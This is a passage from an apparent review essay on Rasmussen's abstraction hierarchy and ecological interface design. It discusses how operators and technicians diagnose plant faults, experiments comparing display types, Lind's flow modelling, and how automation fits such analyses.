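The operator could detect the missing water only because the tank had three suitable instruments. Without the outflow meter, the operator could not have calculated how fast the level should rise. Even with good instruments, a leak of 600 kg an hour could go unnoticed, because if each flowmeter can be off by 1 per cent, their errors can add up to 0.17 kg per second. A normal reading also does not prove that the equipment is sound. Abbott gave the example of a fuel temperature sensor, which can read normally while the fuel line it is attached to is faulty.

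Some faults break a constraint that nobody has thought to include. If the tank's lining corrodes and metal gets into the water, the mass and energy balances will still add up to within the accuracy of any ordinary meter, so knowing them would not help the operator.

Vicente and Rasmussen illustrated this limit with an absurd example in which a person ties a shoe with robot arms while watching 15 meters that show the positions of the arms, the laces and the shoe. If a lace snaps, the person would want to know its tension, but, as they put it, "You have to trust the designer", who never considered tension relevant and provided no meter for it.

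They nevertheless thought that a display based on the hierarchy should allow operators to control a system in abnormal conditions. They argued that the original design and the laws of nature limit the means of dealing with any failure, and that the hierarchy includes both. The argument is sound for natural laws, provided somebody measures the right quantities. It is doubtful for the design, which is likely to be an incomplete guide when a failure is unforeseen. The operator who cools a plant from a fire hydrant uses a means that the cooling system's designer may never have included, and a blob of solder creates a connection that appears on no diagram.

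The argument also depends on the stated purpose being right. Suppose the customer uses the warm water for showers. The tank delivers the agreed flow at 40 °C, both balances hold, and every part is in good condition. But *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease, grows well in water at about that temperature. Someone who reasoned down from the stated purpose would find nothing wrong, because the purpose specified a temperature and left out safety.

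Model-based diagnosis has the same weakness. A program that looks for differences between a device and its model will find none if both contain the designer's mistake. Abbott listed design errors among the problems that remained open. The hierarchy at least has a level where someone could write down the missing requirement, but they would have to look at the people who use the water to notice that it is missing.

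### Who has to know all this?

The argument doesn't require one person to remember all five levels. Somebody has to connect the system's purpose with the physical cause of the failure, but they can consult a drawing, a computer or a colleague.

The display for the simulated reservoirs, for example, draws each balance as a kind of funnel. The width of the top represents the inflow, the width of the bottom the outflow, and the slope of the side shows how fast the level should be changing. With 10 kg per second coming in and 7 going out, an operator could see from the slope that the tank should be filling quickly, and might notice that the water was rising at only a third of the expected speed. Vicente and Rasmussen expected this to spare operators from having to recall the equation. Their later theoretical paper, *Ecological interface design* (1992), made it a general aim that a display should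 never force people to think harder than the task requires.

People can also divide the knowledge between them. A control room operator may spot the missing water and send a technician to look under the tank. The operator has to know enough about the equipment to say what to look for, and the technician has to know enough about the plant to realise that a puddle is worth reporting. In the reactor accidents in Rasmussen's 1969 review, nobody had combined what the maintenance crew could know about their work on the equipment with what the console operator could know about the plant's needs.

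## Does knowledge at several levels help people find new faults?

In the late 1960s Rasmussen gave broken instruments to skilled technicians and recorded them thinking aloud as they searched for the fault. They usually found it, mostly without reasoning back and forth between what the instrument was for and how its circuits worked. This is evidence against the idea that people need several levels to understand a fault.

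How much of a problem this is for the theory depends on which of three claims we mean. The first is that experts use knowledge of several levels when they meet a new fault. The second is that teaching people such knowledge makes them better at finding new faults. The third is that people do better with a display that shows the upper levels. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a display might help people who learn nothing from it, and a course might teach beginners something that experts no longer need.

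### What the technicians did

The technicians were known as efficient troubleshooters. Rasmussen gave them television sets, oscilloscopes and multichannel analysers, which sort and count electrical pulses. Like industrial plants, these instruments contain subsystems that work together, and they show some of the effects of a fault on their screens. The technicians knew how to use each instrument but did not specialise in repairing it.

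By 1969 Rasmussen had thirty cases of technicians looking for faults. In some, a technician who stopped to think about the picture on the screen could almost have identified the fault from it. But even when technicians mentioned the telling feature on the tape, they tended to use it only to decide which subsystem to examine. They then followed a routine. They might first replace vacuum tubes, which often failed, and then compare voltages and waveforms with their normal values. They seldom reasoned from how the circuit worked. Even when Rasmussen set up some faults with an obvious short cut, the technicians found them by the standard method.

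Rasmussen called these conclusions premature but drew a warning from them for display designers. Engineers developing an instrument have to reason from basic principles, presumably because a new circuit has no history of normal readings, but they should not assume that the people who later repair it will think the same way.

In 1976 Rasmussen described a fuller analysis of forty recordings. In ordinary workshop conditions, the technicians made a rapid series of checks and judged each reading separately as normal or abnormal. They relied on a rough mental map of how signals usually travel through electronic equipment, which gave them convenient places to measure and values to expect. But when a measurement was unpleasant or risky to take, they thought carefully about the information they already had and about how that particular instrument was built and functioned.

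This seems sensible, because touching a probe to a circuit takes a few seconds, so ten unnecessary measurements may take less effort than one difficult inference. A reactor operator cannot attach a meter wherever they like and has to rely on the instruments the designers provided. How technicians find faults in a workshop may therefore be a poor guide to how operators find them in a control room, and the technicians' change of method suggests that people do reason about function when they have to.

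Rasmussen also found that the technicians kept to familiar routines even when the information in front of them would have allowed a much shorter search. He thought that they weren't really deciding to do this, and that one habit led to the next "according to the law of least resistance". Someone who works like this may also keep following a routine after it has stopped being useful, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with their procedures.

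Rasmussen would have preferred to study plant operators. In the recordings he had of power station start-ups, the operators talked mostly about the state of the plant and the next task, and rarely about individual readings. They explained their reasoning in more detail only when something unfamiliar came up, which happened too seldom to provide much material, so he studied the technicians instead. As a result, there is least evidence on the situation the theory is meant to explain, in which an operator faces a plant fault that nobody has prepared for.

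### How to find a fault without understanding it

In *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants*, Goodstein (1986) described the technicians' routine more precisely and called it *topographic search*. The searcher compares the faulty system with a map of how it normally works and marks each place they check as good or bad to narrow down the area that contains the fault.

Suppose a television shows a good picture but makes no sound. The picture and sound signals arrive together and separate inside the set, so the parts they share are probably fine. The technician measures the signal halfway along the sound branch. If it is normal there, the fault is further along, and if not, it is earlier. A few more measurements will locate the faulty part. The technician needs to know the signal's route and what it should look like at each point, but not how an amplifier works.

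The alternative is *symptomatic search*, in which a person compares the pattern of readings with the patterns that particular faults produce. An experienced operator may recognise the pattern at once, while someone else may have to look it up in a table of symptoms. If no stored pattern fits, a person can imagine a fault, work out which readings it would cause, and check them against the real ones. Goodstein called this last method hypothesis and test.

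The methods make different demands on the searcher, as Goodstein's comparison of them shows:

| Method | Observations needed | Mental effort | What the searcher depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic search | Many | Low | A map of the system in normal operation |
| Recognising a pattern | Few | Low | Experience of the same fault |
| Looking up symptoms in a table | Varies | Heavy load on memory | An analysis of the fault made in advance |
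| Hypothesis and test | Few | High | A detailed model of how the system functions |

A person facing a new fault can't recognise it from a known pattern or look it up in a table. The remaining strategies are topographic search and hypothesis-and-test, and only the second looks much like the reasoning that Rasmussen's theory calls for. Goodstein considered topographic search less likely to fail when a fault is unknown or several occur at once, because it relies on a description of the working system and needs no model of how the system can fail. Studies in electronics, the petrochemical industry and aviation had also found that skilled troubleshooters develop general strategies that work even on faults they have never seen. According to Goodstein, these strategies "are not based on formal theoretical knowledge of system operation".

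This seriously challenges the theory, since it suggests that an expert can find a new fault without understanding much. But topographic search makes some use of the levels. Goodstein noted that the map can show a system's purposes, its internal functions or its physical layout, and that checking the external functions is a good way to decide where to look inside. A technician who goes from "no sound" to the sound branch is following a means-ends link, though a short one.

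The method also depends on knowing what is normal. A television has one normal state, and the right voltages may be printed on its circuit diagram. In the non-routine work that led to most of the accidents in Rasmussen's 1969 review, many readings are unusual for reasons other than a fault.

In the example of the tank with two missing kilograms, the water level has no normal value while an operator is refilling the tank, because it ought to be changing. The relation between the level and the two flowmeter readings should still hold, but an operator can check it only if they, or whoever designed the display, know the mass balance. Rasmussen made a similar distinction in 1969, when he proposed one kind of display for spotting abnormal values and another, based on the physical relations between readings, for identifying which system was at fault.

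The evidence therefore partly supports the claim that experts use knowledge of several levels. Skilled people reason about how a system functions when information is hard to get, and they can learn things by checking relations between readings that they cannot learn by checking single readings. But the technicians did not usually find faults by reasoning this way, and it may not be the usual method for anyone.

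### Teaching people how a plant works

Experts might manage without theory only because they have so much experience. If so, theory could still help beginners, or anyone facing an unfamiliar fault. Psychologists have tested this by teaching people theory.

In *Diagnosis of plant failures from a control panel*, Shepherd, Marshall and colleagues (1977) compared three ways of training people to identify faults from the instruments of a process plant. One group learned how the plant worked, another learned rules for diagnosis, and a third only practised. The group that learned rules did best on faults that the trainees had not seen in training. The group that learned how the plant worked did no better on these faults than the group that only practised.

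Other work supports this. In *Review and Evaluation of Empirical Research in Troubleshooting*, Morris and Rouse (1985) surveyed the experiments and concluded that teaching theoretical principles is not an effective way to make people good at troubleshooting. They thought that trainees needed guidance in how to use what they knew. In *Learning to Troubleshoot*, Jonassen and Hung (2006) judged that traditional instruction, both in theory and in specific procedures, had failed to develop skills that people could transfer to other problems. Teaching more procedures would therefore not solve the problem either.

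Why would theory help so little? One likely reason is that knowing a principle and knowing when to apply it are different things. A trainee may be able to recite that energy is conserved and still have no idea which two dials to compare. A diagnostic rule fills this gap. For the tank, it might go like this: *if the level is rising more slowly than the flowmeters imply, look at the temperature. If the temperature is steady, look for a leak or check the outflow meter. If it is rising, check the inflow meter and the pipe before the tank.*

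A trainee could follow this rule without having seen the energy equation. It would work for a leak with any cause, including causes the trainer had never thought of. In that sense, a rule can cover new faults, not only match known faults to their remedies.

But somebody had to know both balances to write the rule, which saves the trainee from repeating that person's reasoning about function. The rule also has hidden limits. If the heater is weak, for instance, the trainee could still end up looking for a leak that doesn't exist. Someone who knew the reasoning behind the rule would be more likely to realise why it had failed. So the success of diagnostic rules suggests that the person at the control panel can often rely on someone else's functional knowledge, but it doesn't show that such knowledge is useless.

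The faults in such a test are new to the trainees but not unforeseen in Rasmussen's sense, because the experimenter has to choose every fault beforehand and know the right answer in order to mark the trainees' diagnoses. A set of rules may cover these faults quite well because the same people, or people with similar training, thought of both the rules and the faults. This limitation applies to every experiment on the subject, including those with displays.

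The Nordic project that Goodstein described tried to add diagnostic rules to the training of nuclear operators. Researchers observed or interviewed crews at a power station, kept only the cases in which the crews had made a correct diagnosis and taken suitable action, and looked for patterns in what they had done. The resulting rules ranged from general ones that apply to any plant to ones specific to a particular process in a particular kind of plant. Goodstein wanted operators to have these rules for situations such as the first minutes of a disturbance, when few symptoms have appeared and a crew may jump to a conclusion, or cases where the symptoms match no written instruction.

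The operators who took the course were very satisfied with it, and their instructors wanted to make such training part of the basic curriculum, but this does not show that the operators became better at finding faults. The method of collecting the rules is also weak because crews that reached a wrong diagnosis may have followed the same rules as crews that got it right, and studying only the successes would not reveal this.

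The case for teaching people only how a system works is weak so far. That doesn't quite settle whether the abstraction hierarchy helps people find new faults, because theory lessons typically explain principles, while the hierarchy is supposed to connect those principles to the system's purposes and equipment. The missing connection to equipment is a plausible reason for the theory group's poor results, but a defender of the hierarchy would still need to show that teaching the connections does any better.

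### Six months with a simulated plant

Vicente and several colleagues in Toronto put the upper levels on the screen instead of teaching them in a classroom. Vicente and Rasmussen named this way of building displays ecological interface design. In *Ecological interface design and operator competencies*, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1994) expected that a display built from the hierarchy would help operators learn a correct model of the system, understand it more deeply, and perform better, especially when something unanticipated happened.

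The group tested the idea with an updated version of DURESS, the simulated plant with two heated reservoirs. Half the participants used a traditional display, which resembled an engineer's diagram of the pipes and instruments. The other half used a display that also showed the upper levels, such as the mass and energy balances. Over six months, they started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down, and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. At the end, the two groups swapped displays.

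*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that people with the ecological display generally detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner, but that individuals differed substantially. Only six people took part, three with each display, so one person who was unusually good at this kind of task could make a whole group look good. The length of the experiment is a strength, though. Rasmussen argued in 1969 that one cannot judge how well a display supports diagnosis until operators have used it long enough to form routines, and few experiments have lasted that long.

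In *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente later pointed out other weaknesses in this and similar experiments. Each participant runs the simulated plant in their own way, so the same fault may occur at a bad moment for one person and a convenient moment for another. Someone who isn't using a pump may not even notice when it fails.

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente also noticed a gap in the reasoning. Several experiments had shown that people handled new events better with an ecological display than with a traditional one, but they might have handled familiar events better too. Suppose a display cuts the time for a familiar job from ten minutes to eight, and for an unfamiliar one from fifteen minutes to twelve. It saves a fifth of the time in both cases, so it gives no extra help with unfamiliar jobs. To demonstrate extra help, an experiment has to show that novelty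 slows people down proportionally less when they use the display. The two researchers knew of no experiment that had yet made that comparison under properly matched conditions.

### When the plant slows down

They made the comparison themselves with sixteen engineering students, eight for each display. The students had taken one to three courses in fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and the experimenters balanced the groups for style of thinking. Each student spent about 25 hours on the simulated plant, across 80 trials. In each trial, they had to start the plant, reach the required flows and temperatures, and hold them steady for five minutes.

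For most of the first 60 trials, the plant behaved normally. In the last 20, the experimenters changed its components' response delays, which varied from trial to trial between a tenth and ten times their normal length. Everyone faced the same changes at the same points, so no one got easier ones by luck.

A slow component is hard to handle because people can misread its delayed response. The plant's heaters normally have a time constant of 15 seconds. If a heater responds as a simple lag, it completes about 63 per cent of a change in that time. When the experimenters slowed it tenfold, it would complete less than 10 per cent in the same 15 seconds. Someone who expected the usual response might think they hadn't turned the heater up enough, turn it up further, and find the water far too hot a few minutes later.

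Hajdukiewicz and Vicente compared the last 20 trials with matching trials from the block before. The delays increased the students' times as follows:

| Measure | Traditional display | Ecological display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the trial | 43% longer | 24% longer |
| Time to reach all the targets at first | 99% longer | 93% longer |
| Time spent overshooting and correcting before the plant settled | 112% longer | 58% longer |

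(The total grew by a smaller percentage than its parts because it included the five minutes of steady running, which were the same length in every trial.)

Students who used the ecological display were faster from the beginning, and unfamiliar conditions slowed them down less. Almost all of this second advantage came once the plant was near its targets. In unfamiliar conditions, both groups took about twice as long as before to get the plant that far, but the group with the ecological display had much less trouble making it settle.

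To find out why, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente distinguished between two ways of controlling the plant. An operator might follow a fixed recipe, setting the same valves to the same positions in the same order every time, or aim for a certain flow of water or energy and use whatever valves will produce it. Both methods could work equally well on a normal day, so the experimenters told them apart by looking at each trial at four levels of the hierarchy, leaving out physical form. At each level they plotted how the relevant variables changed over time, then measured how much these paths varied from one trial to the next.

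Suppose a reservoir needs 10 units of water, which can come from either of two streams. Over three trials, an operator takes 10 units from the first stream and none from the second, then 5 from each, then none from the first and 10 from the second. The flow from the first stream has a variance of 16.7, but the total flow is 10 every time, so its variance is zero. The operator uses the equipment differently each time to achieve the same function, which Hajdukiewicz and Vicente call higher-level control. An operator who follows a fixed recipe shows the opposite pattern once the plant changes, because the valve settings stay the same while the results vary.

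In two experiments, the people who adapted well tended to use higher-level control. Functional information was usually not enough unless graphics showed its relations as shapes, such as the funnel for the mass balance. When either the information or the graphics were missing, most people relied on lower-level control and adapted less well.

If the benefit depends on seeing a shape, people may be responding to the picture without understanding the plant any better, like the operator who keeps a needle on its mark, except that the mark now stands for something more useful. A good result with a display is therefore weak evidence that the *operator* has knowledge at several levels. Vicente and Rasmussen would not have minded, since they wanted displays to spare people from difficult reasoning.

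A minority of the students did well despite having the poorer displays, which they made up for by reasoning analytically. Of all the people in these experiments, they come closest to the operator Rasmussen had in mind.

The experiment also leaves out diagnosis, which is a large part of the original problem. The students had to adapt to a plant with unfamiliar, slow components, but they could succeed without working out what had caused the change.

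### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Students in a laboratory may also behave differently from professionals, and a plant with two reservoirs is tiny compared with a power station. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) addressed both concerns in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. They tested six licensed crews from a nuclear power plant in Halden, Norway, on a detailed simulator of the crews' own plant, a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor.

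Lau and colleagues had designed ecological displays only for the secondary side of the plant, so they assessed only the turbine operator in each crew. They compared three types of display. The traditional one was a computer version of the plant's old wall panels. The advanced one added some graphics and small trend charts that process experts had chosen. The ecological one came from an analysis of the plant at several levels. All three gave the same alarm information.

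Every crew worked through six scenarios. The plant's written procedures covered the problem in only three of them. For the first five to ten minutes of each scenario, something had started to go wrong but no alarm had sounded. After the alarm, the crew had another 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the problem. An expert watched and scored what the operator noticed, said and did against a list of ideal responses that experts had drawn up beforehand.

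Lau and colleagues expected the ecological displays to help most in the scenarios without procedures. In those scenarios, the displays gave a clear advantage before the alarm, when the operator was monitoring a plant that still looked more or less normal, but made little difference afterward. In the scenarios with procedures, they made little difference at any time.

The advantage before the alarm fits the theory well. Nobody had written an alarm or a procedure for the early signs of these problems, so a display that showed only individual readings gave the operator little reason to worry. A display that shows how the readings should be related can reveal a problem before any single reading is out of range. Lau and colleagues also argued that early detection is valuable because it gives a crew time to act before a small deviation becomes serious.

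The lack of an advantage after the alarm fits the theory badly, because Rasmussen's main concern was that operators would fail to work out what was wrong, and this is when they had to do it. Inexperience with the new displays may explain the result. The crews had trained on them for about seven hours, well short of Rasmussen's own standard for a fair test, after years of experience with traditional displays. Under pressure, they may also have gone back to habits that did not depend on the display. Or ecological displays may be better at helping people notice a problem than at helping them solve it.

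The main finding depends on how six turbine operators performed with the ecological displays in one short period each, because each crew used each display in only one scenario without procedures. A pattern this strong would occur about 2 per cent of the time if the displays had no real effect on it, and it accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores. Across all the scenarios and periods, the three types of display did not differ reliably. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators found their work, and the expert who awarded the points could presumably see which display was in use.

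Still, this is the most realistic of these experiments, and it agrees in part with the simpler ones. Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed a larger set in *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*. They concluded that such displays had been "remarkably successful" where natural laws govern the work, as in process control, but that designers had largely ignored work that depends mainly on people's intentions, such as searching for information. The best-supported claim about knowledge at several levels is therefore that displaying it helps, but most of the support comes from one kind of system.

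### Do people learn anything from the display?

A display can fail along with the rest of the plant, and an operator may move to a different plant. It would be better if operators kept some of the understanding they gained from using the display, as Christoffersen and colleagues hoped in 1994.

To test this, researchers need a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on how well someone controls the plant. One measure Hajdukiewicz and Vicente used is the control recipe, in which participants write instructions for running the plant in enough detail for a stranger to follow. A recipe might say "set the valve to 6 and wait a minute" or "bring in as much water as the customer is taking out". The second version suggests that the writer thinks about functions as well as equipment. But people can do things they can't explain and repeat explanations they don't use, so a recipe is only indirect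 evidence of understanding.

Vicente (1992), in *Memory recall in a process control system*, borrowed another method from research on chess. Strong chess players can remember a position from a real game after a brief look because they see meaningful groups of pieces where a beginner sees only separate ones. Vicente showed experts and novices sequences of events in a simulated heating plant, on two different displays, and tested how well their memory reflected their expertise and the quality of the display. Such a test has the advantage of not depending on a particular fault, but a person who remembers the state of a plant may not know what to do about it.

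Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1998), in *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design on deep knowledge*, examined what participants in the six-month experiment had learned. The ecological display could lead people to organise their knowledge around the plant's functions, but only if they actively thought about what it showed them. These people also performed well. People who took a more superficial approach ended up with shallow knowledge and performed poorly, although no worse than people with the traditional display. With so few participants, these results are closer to a set of case studies than to a general law. Still, they could explain the large individual differences in the fault trials, and they are a reason to doubt that operators absorb the upper levels just by looking at them every day.

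There is less evidence about beginners. Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues (2017) observed in *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness* that most evaluations of ecological displays have used experts or people who already had some training. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* describes an experiment at Delft in the Netherlands in which 16 students, all novices in air traffic control, learned to spot aircraft on course to come too close together and to direct them apart. One group learned with an ecological display and the other from instructions. In the final sessions, the researchers took away the extra support and changed the task to see what the students could carry over.

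The two groups did about equally well in these final sessions. An experiment with 16 people could easily miss a modest difference, but the results give no evidence that the display had made people better controllers.

The students did think differently, however. They spoke their thoughts aloud, and the researchers sorted these comments using Rasmussen's decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing that something needs attention and acting on it. An experienced person can skip steps by going straight from a familiar signal to a familiar response. The students who had learned with the ecological display skipped steps less often and did more laborious reasoning. They also thought more about goals beyond keeping the aircraft apart, and this affected how they controlled the traffic.

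The researchers took this as a sign that ecological displays can contribute to the early stages of deep knowledge. That is reasonable, since someone who has practised thinking about goals may be better prepared when the usual responses fail. But laborious reasoning is slow, and the students with the display scored no better than the others. To find out whether the reasoning helps, researchers would have to bring both groups back later and give them a problem that neither had learned to solve.

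## Are the levels well defined, and do they fit every system?

The experiments on displays relied on the levels without testing how they were defined. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente could compare how students controlled the plant at different levels only because someone had already assigned flows to one level and valve settings to another. If another analyst could reasonably have assigned these variables differently, it is less clear what people gain from a display that shows the upper levels.

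Morten Lind, the engineer who wrote about the hierarchy with Rasmussen in the early 1980s, later criticised it in detail in *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003). Lind concluded that the levels and the links between them were vaguely defined. Lind also wanted analysts to give up the fixed number of levels and think harder about how they identify the levels of a particular system.

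### Lind's objections

Lind took the examples from power plants, which the hierarchy ought to fit well. Amelink reviewed the objections and answered some of them in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* (2010).

One objection was that flows of mass and energy, the usual content of abstract function, are not enough to define what a power plant is for. Suppose a plant releases 1,000 megawatts of heat from coal, sends out 400 megawatts as electricity and puts the other 600 into a river. If the owners first run the warm water through greenhouses and charge the growers for it, part of the waste becomes a product, but the energy balance still adds up. The balance also leaves out the price of coal and whether anyone wants the electricity at a given hour. An analyst therefore cannot infer the plant's purpose from the balances alone. Lind thought that abstract function needed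 other terms as well.

Amelink replied that Rasmussen never limited this level to mass and energy, and never prescribed the number of levels or their labels. That is fair, since Rasmussen and colleagues had put money and priorities at this level by 1990. But if analysts can add whatever terms they need, they have no definition to check the result against. Amelink accepted that this openness leaves analysts without guidance on what to put at each level.

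Lind also objected that the word "function" has two different meanings in the hierarchy. A pump can move water because of how it is built, whereas a coin has its value because people agree to accept it. Rasmussen's rule that causes come from the levels below works when a pump stops pumping, because something physical has changed and an inspection may reveal it. The rule fails when a government withdraws a coin, because the coin loses its value without any physical change.

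Means and ends can also form a circle. In a power plant, a pump feeds water to the boiler, which helps to make electricity, and the electricity may drive the pump. Each is then a means to the other, which a hierarchy with a top and a bottom cannot show. Amelink agreed and advised analysts to avoid drawing such loops. But an operator might need to know about this one, because a station that has lost all power may be unable to restart without electricity from elsewhere.

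Amelink had a better answer to Lind's complaint about the grid of levels and parts. Analysts often fill in only the grid's diagonal, which reduces the two dimensions to one. According to Amelink, Rasmussen generally meant analysts to divide the system into parts separately at each level. Popular examples instead use the same parts at every level, and analysts have copied them.

### Flows with defined meanings

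Lind's alternative, multilevel flow modelling, began as an addition to the hierarchy. In *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, Rasmussen and Lind (1982) used flows of mass, energy and information as a common language for describing control tasks at every level.

In a flow model, an *objective* is a state that somebody wants, such as a certain water level. *Flow functions* describe what happens to mass or energy: a source supplies it, a transport moves it, a storage holds it, a barrier blocks it, and a sink receives it. Connected functions form a *flow structure*, and several named types of link join these structures to one another and to the objectives.

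Lind (2011), in *Control functions in MFM*, explained a model of a heat transfer loop that had served as a template for modelling Monju, a Japanese nuclear plant. A pump drives water around a circuit between two heat exchangers. The water picks up heat at one and gives it up at the other. The model has three flow structures:

1. Electrical energy drives the pump and sets the water moving, with some loss to friction.
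2. Water circulates, and the walls of the heat exchangers act as barriers that keep it in the circuit.
3. Heat travels from the source, through the loop, to the sink.

The first structure *produces* the second, and the second *mediates* the third because the moving water carries the heat. One flow of energy is therefore the means to a flow of water, which is the means to another flow of energy.

The five levels don't fit this case well. If all flows of mass and energy belong to abstract function, that one level contains a chain of three means and ends. An analyst could move the circulating water down to generalized function, but would then have to move the energy that drives the pump lower still, even though it is as much an energy flow as the heat is. Because the number of steps depends on the plant, there is good reason to let the plant determine the number of levels.

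Flow models also make the connections within a level more precise. In Lind's model of a water tank, the water level *influences* the outflow, because deeper water pushes harder, but not the inflow, which the pump determines. A low water level could therefore explain a falling outflow but not a falling inflow. A means-ends link from the tank to "storing water" does not include this information.

Barriers are useful in flow models because equipment often has to let one thing through and stop another. Lind and Zhang (2014), in *Functional Modelling for Fault Diagnosis and its application for NPP*, described a ship's engine in which a heat exchanger passes heat from fresh water to seawater while keeping the seawater out of the engine. A crack in the exchanger's wall might hardly affect the cooling, so an operator who thought of the exchanger only as "cooling" could miss it. A flow model represents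 the crack as a failed barrier.

Despite this precision, functional models are qualitative, as Lind and Zhang pointed out. They show which functions depend on which, but not by how much. For the tank that was losing 2 kg of water per second, a flow model could suggest a leak as a possible cause, but only arithmetic on the meter readings would show that water was missing.

Lind also conceded in 2003 that any attempt to clarify the hierarchy's terms would reduce the range of systems it fits. A flow model suits a boiler but would be of little use to a hospital manager. Building a flow model also still requires the analyst's judgement. *Lessons Learnt by Using Industrial Engineering Documents Information* recommends that modellers first choose a boundary for the system and break down its objectives, and two engineers could do either step differently.

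### Do two analysts draw the same hierarchy?

Analysts disagree about which level things belong to, as we would expect if the definitions are as loose as Lind thought. In *Work Domain Analysis*, a review written for the Australian defence department, Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005) examined published hierarchies and found that some analysts put safety at the level of functional purpose and others one level down. Some filled the third level with functions that any equipment could perform, as Rasmussen intended, while others used processes tied to particular equipment.

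Naikar and colleagues thought many of these choices could be defended. One model might treat safety as an aim, while another might treat it as a standard for measuring performance, such as "minimise number of injuries". They preferred to put the aim at the top and the measure below it, but thought it more important that a model reflect how workers reason. They wrote that safety belongs at the fourth level if that is where workers think about it.

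This advice is hard to follow, because analysts must define the levels before they can tell which one workers are reasoning at. Naikar and colleagues also relayed Rasmussen's warning that people in well-established jobs may forget the reasons behind their routines and invent plausible ones.

Two teams independently modelled similar naval combat vessels at about the same time, and members of both then compared the results. They published a first version of the comparison as *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* and a fuller one two years later as *Lessons From a Comparison of Work Domain Models* (Burns, Bisantz and Roth, 2004). In the later paper, they wrote that they knew of no earlier explicit comparison of this kind. The models had similar content and similar types of entries, which the researchers took as evidence that the method captures something fundamental about a system's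 purposes and constraints. Some of the differences arose because one team's model was broader or more detailed.

The teams also had deeper disagreements about whether to include sensors, whether to describe the ship and its surroundings in one model or several, and how to represent the abstract constraints.

The disagreement about sensors could matter a great deal in an emergency. When the tank seemed to be losing water, two of the three explanations were faulty meters. A hierarchy that left out the meters could not have represented either explanation, and an operator who relied on it might have immediately looked for a leak. The disagreement about abstract constraints also matters, because that is the level Lind found hardest to define.

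It is hard to tell how much agreement the comparison shows. The ships were similar but not identical, so a difference between the models could reflect a real difference between the ships. The researchers were also judging their own work. A stricter test would be to give several analysts the same documents about one plant and count how often they put an item on the same level. The count would have to allow for chance, since two analysts who spread items randomly and evenly over five levels would still agree about one time in five.

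### Where the autopilot belongs

Analysts disagree about automation for a similar reason. A hierarchy is supposed to describe the system being controlled and leave out the people or machines that control it. The two were fairly easy to separate when an operator turned the valves by hand, but a modern machine contains many controllers. Amelink gave the example of a car engine that depends on a computer. An engineer who designs a cruise control has to treat the engine and its computer as a single unit, so a hierarchy without automation would leave out part of what the cruise control acts on.

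Amelink proposed that the hierarchy include automation that already exists and leave out whatever the engineer is about to design. This makes sense for a designer, although the same autopilot then belongs in one project's hierarchy and not in another's. For an operator facing a fault, all the automation already exists, so the hierarchy should include all of it.

To see whether the five levels could hold it, Amelink analysed the Total Energy Control System, an automatic flight control system from the 1970s and 1980s. Its design depends on a fact about flying that the usual controls hide. Pilots often use one control for speed and another for height, but the two are linked through energy. An aircraft of mass m, flying at speed V and height h, has a total energy of

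E = ½mV² + mgh

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The throttle changes the total, by adding more or less energy than drag removes. The elevator, a movable surface on the tail, mostly shifts energy between speed and height. If a pilot uses it to slow the aircraft from 80 to 70 metres per second while the total stays the same, the aircraft climbs by (80² − 70²)/2g, or about 76 metres.

Manual flight fits the hierarchy well. The purpose, to follow the intended speed and height, is at the top, the energy relations are in the middle, and the throttle and elevator are at the bottom. The automatic system was harder to place. Amelink had to search for a suitable interpretation of each level, and the many design constraints obscured the energy principles. Combining some functions made those principles visible again but left out other parts of the design.

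Amelink's solution was to stack several hierarchies, one for each control problem. In a later analysis of small drones, the hierarchies ran from flight itself, through flight control and navigation, to missions that several drones carry out together. Each controller handles a problem so that the controller above it can use the result as a means. For example, once an autopilot can hold a course, a navigator can use that ability. If the autopilot fails, holding the course becomes a problem again, and someone has to take over flying the aircraft.

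Lind had reached a related conclusion, that an industrial process needs at least two closely linked hierarchies, one for the process and one for its control. The crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam in February 2009 supports this. The Dutch Safety Board, which Amelink quoted, found that the crew had no information about how a failed radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, affected the automatic throttle. The only indication of the throttle's incorrect mode was the word "RETARD". A display of the aircraft's energy might have shown the crew that the aircraft was losing energy. To learn why, they would have needed to know how the altimeter and the throttle were connected, and that connection is part of the control system.

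Stacked hierarchies may well be an improvement, but Amelink argued for them only in theory and did not test them in an experiment. They also give an operator more to learn.

Flow models describe a controller more compactly, by its purpose. Lind borrowed the definitions from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who defined an action by the state before it, the state after it, and the state that would have followed without it. This gives four basic kinds of control, illustrated here with the water tank.

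| Control function | Before | After | Without the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The tank is not full | It is full | It would not be full | Filling the tank |
| Regulation | The water is at 40 °C | It is at 40 °C | It would not be at 40 °C | Adjusting the heater when demand changes |
| Tripping | The heater is on | It is off | It would still be on | Cutting the power when the water gets too hot |
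| Interlocking | The heater is off | It is off | It would be on | Blocking the switch while the tank is empty |

The column for what would otherwise have happened is especially useful for regulation and interlocking, because nothing visible changes when they work. Lind also noted that physically identical actions can have different purposes. A controller might turn off the heater to save money or to prevent a fire, and an operator should know which before turning it back on.

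### When people make the rules

Rasmussen called systems governed by physical laws, such as pumps and aircraft, *causal*. He contrasted them with *intentional* systems, such as offices or libraries, in which people's aims, rules and values largely determine what happens. Many systems are a mixture. Naikar and colleagues cited a study of factories by Kinsley, Sharit and Vicente, who found that workers could choose the order in which a machine handled jobs and the route a part took through the building. In a chemical plant, the layout of the pipes determines most such choices in advance.

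To make the hierarchy fit both kinds of system, Rasmussen later suggested new names for the levels. Naikar and colleagues adopted them and applied them to an ordinary home:

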